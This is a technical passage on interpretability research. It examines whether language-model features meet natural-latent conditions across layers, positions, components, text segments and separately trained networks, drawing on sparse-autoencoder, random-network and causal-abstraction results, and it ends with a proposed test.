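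The number of steps on a path also depends on how the model is divided into nodes. Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand, for example three that respond to "digital" in different contexts, because no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed. Merging a chain of features into one node shortens the path without changing the model. The choice of comparison prompt can also affect which heads stand out. Ferrando and Voita examined how GPT-2 small completes "from the year XXYY to the year XX" with a later year. The heads involved in comparing numbers seemed no more important there than in a comparison prompt ending in 01, but they did stand out when the comparison prompt ended in 00.

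A Telephone argument needs a blanket that intercepts every path, and the transformer's graph has one. Any path from position 2 to position 8 must cross each layer at one of the positions from 2 through 8. With the rest of the text held fixed, the seven vectors at those positions in a given layer therefore separate the token at position 2 from everything computed at position 8 in later layers. A gap of 127 tokens requires 128 vectors, so the blanket grows with token distance. But it always includes the vector at position 2, which usually retains enough information to identify the token.

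Removing weak arrows would make the blanket smaller but only approximate, because softmax never makes an attention weight exactly zero. Researchers would also have to choose the threshold, and which arrows remained would depend on the prompt. For example, if the prompt includes a question about the result of a coin flip mentioned earlier, the path from that result to the answer will be among the strongest in the graph.

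## Which division into parts could show that an internal feature is a natural abstraction

In an ordinary full-attention transformer, none of the four distances gives a chain along which most detail disappears. Natural latents require only a division into parts, so a suitable division might show that a feature is a natural abstraction without using a distance. The candidate parts are the layers at one position, the positions at one layer, groups of strongly coupled components, segments of the input text, and separately trained networks. The works below do not apply the natural-latent conditions to these divisions, so the verdicts are inferences from their results.

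### Layers at one position

If the parts are the vectors at one position in a text, one from each layer, then each vector identifies the whole text up to that position once attention has run. That text meets both conditions for a natural latent exactly. It can be recovered from any one layer, and the vectors are independent given the text because it fixes them all. Wentworth and Lorell prove that two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so every natural latent over the layers is an encoding of that whole text, and no single feature qualifies.

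A researcher could avoid this by reducing each part to what one readout finds there. Let $B$ be 1 if the text has an odd number of letters and 0 if it has an even number. Suppose layer 3 writes $B$ along a direction that no other component writes to. Layers 4 to 11 of GPT-2 small can then all read it. If $R_\ell$ is the value that the readout finds at layer $\ell$,

$$H(B \mid R_\ell) = 0, \qquad P(R_4,\dots,R_{11} \mid B) = \prod_{\ell=4}^{11} P(R_\ell \mid B)$$

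The bit satisfies the redundancy and mediation conditions with no error, although it carries no information about the world that the text describes. The text's topic, if stored in the same way, would satisfy the same equations, so dividing the model into layers doesn't distinguish an abstraction from a stored bit.

Layers can also fail the rewriting test. Suppose a feature can be read out only from the vector that layer 7 receives. Inserting an empty layer before layer 7 creates a second copy of that vector without changing the model's outputs. The feature can now still be read out after any one part is removed, so it passes the leave-one-out form of redundancy. It still fails the stricter form, in which each part alone must determine the feature.

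### How features behave across layers

Stored bits would matter less if real features behaved differently from them. Researchers look for features with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one autoencoder on the residual-stream vectors from every layer of a model, so that all layers shared a dictionary. They did this for Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights, GPT-2 small, and small Gemma and Llama models. Using up to 32 features per vector, the autoencoders left 8% to 11% of the variance unexplained in the Pythia models and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B.

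Lawson and colleagues found that, for a single token, most features were active at only one layer, and that this layer varied from token to token. They had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, because what a layer writes to the residual stream persists.

They measured a feature's spread over the layers by the variance of the layer number at which it is active. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 3 on half the tokens and only at layer 9 on the others. The variance is 9 over all tokens but zero for any single token. If the feature were equally active in layers 3 to 9 on every token, both variances would be 4. In the Pythia models, the variance for a single token was about 1% to 10% of the same feature's variance over all tokens. Over all tokens, a typical feature was spread widely over the layers, with a variance 54% to 88% as large as that of all features pooled.

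Lawson and colleagues also used the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues to translate each layer's vectors into a form closer to the last layer's. Activity for a single token then spread over somewhat more layers, while the 54% to 88% figure fell to between 37% and 41%. Differences between the layers' coordinate systems are therefore not the whole explanation.

These results are consistent with the proof that every layer preserves the text. The information is still there, but the dictionary represents it with different features. The limit of 32 features may contribute, because a fading write can drop out of the top 32 even if a dedicated readout could still detect it.

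If most features are active only briefly, choosing the few that persist as candidates for natural abstractions would favour stored information, because a bit stored in a direction that nothing else writes to would persist best.

One could also join the vectors from all layers and describe them with a single set of features. Lawson and colleagues began with this design and dropped it, partly because it cannot show how a feature's activity changes from layer to layer. It would also make redundancy harder to establish, because each feature would be computed from all layers together and a researcher would still have to check whether each layer alone determines it.

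*ReSAE* (2026) offers a way to remove stored information. It predicts the vector at a later layer from the vector at an earlier one with a linear map, and trains the autoencoder on what the prediction misses. For layers 4 and 9, the remainder is

$$r_9 = h_9 - (A\,h_4 + c)$$

where $h_4$ and $h_9$ are the vectors at one position and $A$ and $c$ are fitted to data. A bit that layer 3 stored in a fixed direction is already in $h_4$, so a good fit removes it from $r_9$. But the map sees only one position. If attention copies a coin flip from elsewhere in the text after layer 4, the coin flip counts as new information and stays in the remainder.

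### Positions at one layer

The parts could be the vectors at different positions in a single layer. For the text "The cat sat on", they could be the vectors at "cat", "sat" and "on" in some layer after the first. Each vector determines the text up to its position, so the vector at "on" also determines the text that produced the other two.

Only "The cat" can be recovered from every vector on its own. But conditioning on "The cat" does not make the vectors independent, because those at "sat" and "on" both still reveal the word "sat". Under the stricter form of redundancy, no natural latent exists unless the earlier text makes the later words certain. Under the leave-one-out form, the natural latent is "The cat sat", the text up to the second-to-last position.

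So the latent is either missing or nearly the whole text. It includes the result of a coin flip near the beginning, since every later vector contains that result. In the embeddings, before attention has copied anything, each vector contains only its own token and position, so dividing by position amounts to dividing the text.

### Components grouped by coupling

Wang grouped the heads of GPT-2 small into five communities, which could also serve as parts. A part's value would be everything that its heads write for a given text. Wang chose no behaviour in advance, but the clustering depends on a threshold.

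However, the communities are poorly separated. Each spans most of the model's layers, so one community can write something that another reads, transforms and passes back to the first within a single run. A bit in a direction that all five communities read could end up in what each of them writes.

It is also unclear whether a community handles only one kind of information, because the community with all five induction heads also contains two of the three heads that earlier researchers had identified as copying names in sentences like the one about John and Mary.

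Ablation experiments do not settle whether components share information. If other heads compensate when a researcher disables one, they can do a similar job, but they may not have encoded the same variable before the ablation. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) reports that autoencoders find different features in the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output of the same layer, so a feature found in one of them need not be redundant across all three.

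Wang notes that dictionary features could be added to the map as readers and writers, as heads are, but leaves this to future work. Groups of features might make better parts than groups of heads, though they would still share one residual stream.

### Segments of the input text

The parts can also lie outside the network. Suppose we divide a document into four segments, and its topic $T$ is sport or finance with equal probability. Suppose also that each segment, read alone, points to the wrong topic 10% of the time, and that these errors are independent. The segments are then independent given the topic, so mediation holds by assumption.

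To test redundancy, leave out one segment and see what the other three indicate. They agree in 73% of cases, which leaves 0.015 bits of uncertainty about the topic. In the remaining 27% they split two to one, the majority is right nine times out of ten, and 0.469 bits remain. On average,

$$H(T \mid X_{\neq j}) = 0.73 \times 0.015 + 0.27 \times 0.469 \approx 0.14 \text{ bits}$$

Suppose the arbitrary bit is whether the first segment has an odd number of letters. The other three segments carry no information about this, so omitting the first leaves a full bit of uncertainty. When the parts were layers, the same sort of bit passed the test without error.

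The topic meets the stricter condition less well, because a single segment leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. Longer segments would leave less, for example 0.08 bits if each one pointed to the wrong topic only 1% of the time. Because the result depends on segment length, a researcher has to fix that length in advance, as with the rolls of a biased die.

Dividing a document into segments does not exclude every arbitrary bit. If a publisher flipped a coin once and printed the result at the top of every page, the result would be redundant over pages. It would be a real regularity of that document, but useless for reading any other. Testing over documents with different formats and publishers would remove most such cases.

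Mediation is harder to achieve in real text. A latent that makes two halves of a document independent must contain at least as much information as the halves share. In the toy example, two segments share only 0.32 bits, so a one-bit topic is enough. In real documents, the halves also share an author, a style and a cast of characters, so a topic alone cannot make them independent. Chen and colleagues estimated in *L²M* that the shared information keeps growing with length over thousands of tokens.

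Redundancy is still informative without mediation, because of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem that a mediator determines anything redundant. For two parts the bound takes a few lines to derive. Let $\Lambda$ be any latent that makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent. The uncertainty about $T$ given $\Lambda$ is what $X_1$ would remove plus what would remain after it:

$$H(T \mid \Lambda) = I(T; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + H(T \mid X_1, \Lambda)$$

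The last term is at most $H(T \mid X_1)$. The first is at most $H(T \mid X_2)$, because $X_1$ adds nothing about $X_2$ once $\Lambda$ is known, and can therefore help only with the part of $T$ that $X_2$ leaves open. Hence

$$H(T \mid \Lambda) \le H(T \mid X_1) + H(T \mid X_2)$$

If each half of a document leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the topic, any latent that fully explains what the halves share leaves at most 0.16 bits. A learner with such a latent therefore has nearly all the information about the topic, but may not represent the topic as a separate feature.

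### Separately trained networks

If two networks trained from different initial weights read the same prompt, each one's last-token vector identifies that prompt, even though the networks exchange nothing while they run. The natural latent over the two networks is then the whole prompt, as it was over the layers of a single network, and the result of a coin flip stated in the prompt can be recovered from both.

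Wentworth and Lorell's theorem suggests treating the networks instead as Alice and Bob, who both observe the same parts, such as two segments of text. Once the parts are fixed, we can test the prediction that the networks agree on a natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell cite the success of grafting and merging separately trained networks as a sign that such networks converge on common representations. The evidence is weaker for learners in general, since today's language models could agree only because they have similar architectures and learn from overlapping collections of human writing.

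### Features in random networks

Agreement may not require training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on three random versions of each. The first version replaced every weight with noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix. The second did the same but kept the trained embeddings, and the third used the weights from before training. As a control, they ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had no consistent vector.

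They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A Llama model with 70 billion weights described each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the words highlighted in a text had activated the feature. For the larger models, the scores on random networks were close to those on trained networks, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between random and trained networks was wider in the smallest models.

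Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve structure already in the text. Suppose a vector is the sum of a few feature directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $WDz$, which changes the directions but keeps the same features active at the same times, so an autoencoder can still find the features. Toy experiments also suggested that random MLPs can make their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

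Heap and colleagues also calculated the entropy of each feature's activity, which measures how evenly the activity is spread over different tokens, and this did distinguish trained models from random ones. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose with depth, while features in random models mostly stayed tied to one token or a few. High entropy alone does not indicate abstraction, because the control with noisy embeddings also had high entropy.

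This affects comparisons between text segments as well as between networks. In a report on a football match, a random network could have a feature for "goalkeeper" that is active in several segments, and another random network could have a matching feature. The feature would then be redundant across segments and shared between networks, although neither network had learned anything. The result from Heap and colleagues means that a claim about learned abstraction needs a comparison with random weights. They do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing learned in trained models.

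Failed matches are also ambiguous, because two networks may represent the same thing even when their dictionaries do not match. This could happen if the dictionary varies between training runs of the sparse autoencoder. Heap and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on this by Paulo and Belrose, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

### The divisions compared

The table applies the five tests to each division. For separate networks, it assumes that they read the same prompt.

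| Division | Parts fixed in advance | Chain or blanket between parts | Some information disappears | Same result after rewriting | Stored bit fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers at one position | Yes | Only trivially, because each vector identifies the text | No | Not always, since an empty layer adds a copy | No |
| Positions at one layer | Yes | No, attention copies between them | Not about earlier text | Yes | No, if the bit appears early |
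| Components grouped by coupling | Mostly, apart from the clustering threshold | No, groups write to each other across layers | Possibly, since components differ in their features | Yes, for rotations | No, if every group reads the bit |
| Segments of the input text | Yes, if the length is fixed too | Only if some latent explains all they share | Yes, most details of one segment are absent from the others | Yes, the text does not depend on the weights | Yes, unless the text repeats the bit |
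| Separately trained networks | Yes | No, both read the same prompt | No, each vector identifies the prompt | Yes | No |

Text segments are the best choice of parts, mainly because the network has not yet copied anything between them. Their weakness is that a single feature will rarely satisfy the mediation condition in ordinary text.

### Connecting the text to the network

This test concerns only the data, because the topic is redundant over the segments even if no network ever reads them. A claim about an internal feature therefore needs two further conditions.

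The network must have a variable $F$ of its own that carries the latent, so that $H(T \mid F)$ is small. $F$ can leave more uncertainty about the latent than the text does. If a network reads three of the segments in the example and records only which topic the majority indicates, $F$ is wrong 2.8% of the time and leaves 0.18 bits of uncertainty about the topic. The three segments themselves leave 0.14 bits, because $F$ omits whether they were unanimous.

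The network must also use $F$. If a researcher changes $F$ from sport to finance and leaves everything else alone, the network's predictions should change as they would for a text about finance. Without this condition, a random network could qualify, because its vectors still depend on the words in the text and a readout might identify the topic from them even though the network's predictions are worthless. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of such use in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where swaps through the J-space changed the model's answers far more often than swaps through the remainder.

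If the network reads the whole document at once, attention can copy the topic from the first segment into the vectors for the third. Finding the topic in those vectors would then be only weak evidence that the third segment's own text indicates it. Attention could also copy the result of a coin flip mentioned only once, which would make it look as redundant as the topic. Running the network on each segment separately prevents this.

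### What unrestricted maps do to such claims

Whether a network has a variable for the topic also depends on how complicated a readout researchers allow. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction with no limit on that complexity. In causal abstraction, researchers say that a network implements a simpler algorithm if changing the network's internal state has the same effect as changing a variable in the algorithm.

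One of their tasks is to decide whether $(a=b)=(c=d)$ is true. The algorithm first decides whether $a=b$, then whether $c=d$, and compares the two results. For the input (1, 2, 2, 4), both comparisons are false, so the answer is "true". To test whether a network works this way, researchers proceed as follows:

1. They train a reversible map that turns the network's state at a layer into new coordinates, and reserve some of these for the result of $a=b$.
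2. They run the network on (1, 2, 2, 4) and on another input, such as (6, 6, 3, 3), for which $a=b$ is true.
3. They copy the reserved coordinates from the second run into the first and convert the result back into an ordinary network state.
4. They let the network finish. The algorithm now compares "true" with "false", so the network should answer "false".

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the right answer. Most researchers allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, arbitrarily powerful maps can match any network perfectly to any algorithm.

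Roughly, if every input produces a different state, a flexible enough map can identify the input from its state, look up whatever value the algorithm would compute, and put that value in the reserved coordinates. After the swap, the reverse map has to produce a state that makes the network give the required answer, and another assumption ensures that such a state exists. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that transformer language models produce distinct states for distinct inputs at the last token, a property called injectivity. Injectivity makes the chain of layers uninformative, and it also helps to make unrestricted maps uninformative.

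The experimental results are consistent with the theorem. With non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on sentences like the one about John and Mary in randomly initialised language models. They also found a match for the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do this task. The map needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as training progressed, so its complexity reflects something about what a network has learned. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies.

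Natural-latent theory also ignores how hard information is to extract. That is harmless when measuring how much information two parts share, but a claim that a network has a concept needs a limit on how complex the readout can be. Linear readouts are a reasonable choice for the residual stream because rotating the stream only rotates the readout. But random networks also preserve a good deal of structure that a linear method can find, so linear readouts are not a complete safeguard.

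*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) recovers high-level variables from a network's internal measurements without starting from a proposed algorithm. It proves that this is possible, up to simple changes in how the variables are written, if the measurements meet certain structural assumptions. In a small network trained on a divisibility task, one recovered variable had an average correlation of 0.80 with a concept that the network might use. Two other concepts reached 0.55 and 0.32 on a related measure, while negative controls reached at most 0.14. A low score is hard to interpret because the network may solve the task in another way, for example with a heuristic that works only for numbers up to a million.

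### A test that combines the conditions

An experiment on whether a trained network has a natural abstraction for a topic could combine these safeguards:

1. Before looking at any feature, choose the segment length, the layer and the type of readout. Cut documents into segments and discard some text between them.
2. Run the network on each segment separately, so that attention cannot copy between segments.
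3. Train a linear readout on one set of documents. On another set, measure how well its results for three segments predict its result for the fourth, and compare this with segments taken from different documents.
4. Repeat the measurement with a randomly initialised network of the same design, and with an arbitrary bit such as whether the number of letters in the first segment is odd.
5. In a new run, change the variable while the trained network reads one segment, and check whether its predictions for a later segment change as a different topic would require.
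6. Test whether an equally simple readout recovers the same variable from a second network, trained from different initial weights and preferably on different text.

The random network is hardest to beat when single words reveal the topic, as "goalkeeper" does for football. A topic that different segments express in different words would be a better candidate, because a readout that relied on particular words would fail on new segments. A linear readout's failure would be less conclusive than its success, because it could miss a concept that the network uses but encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues point to evidence that networks encode some concepts this way.
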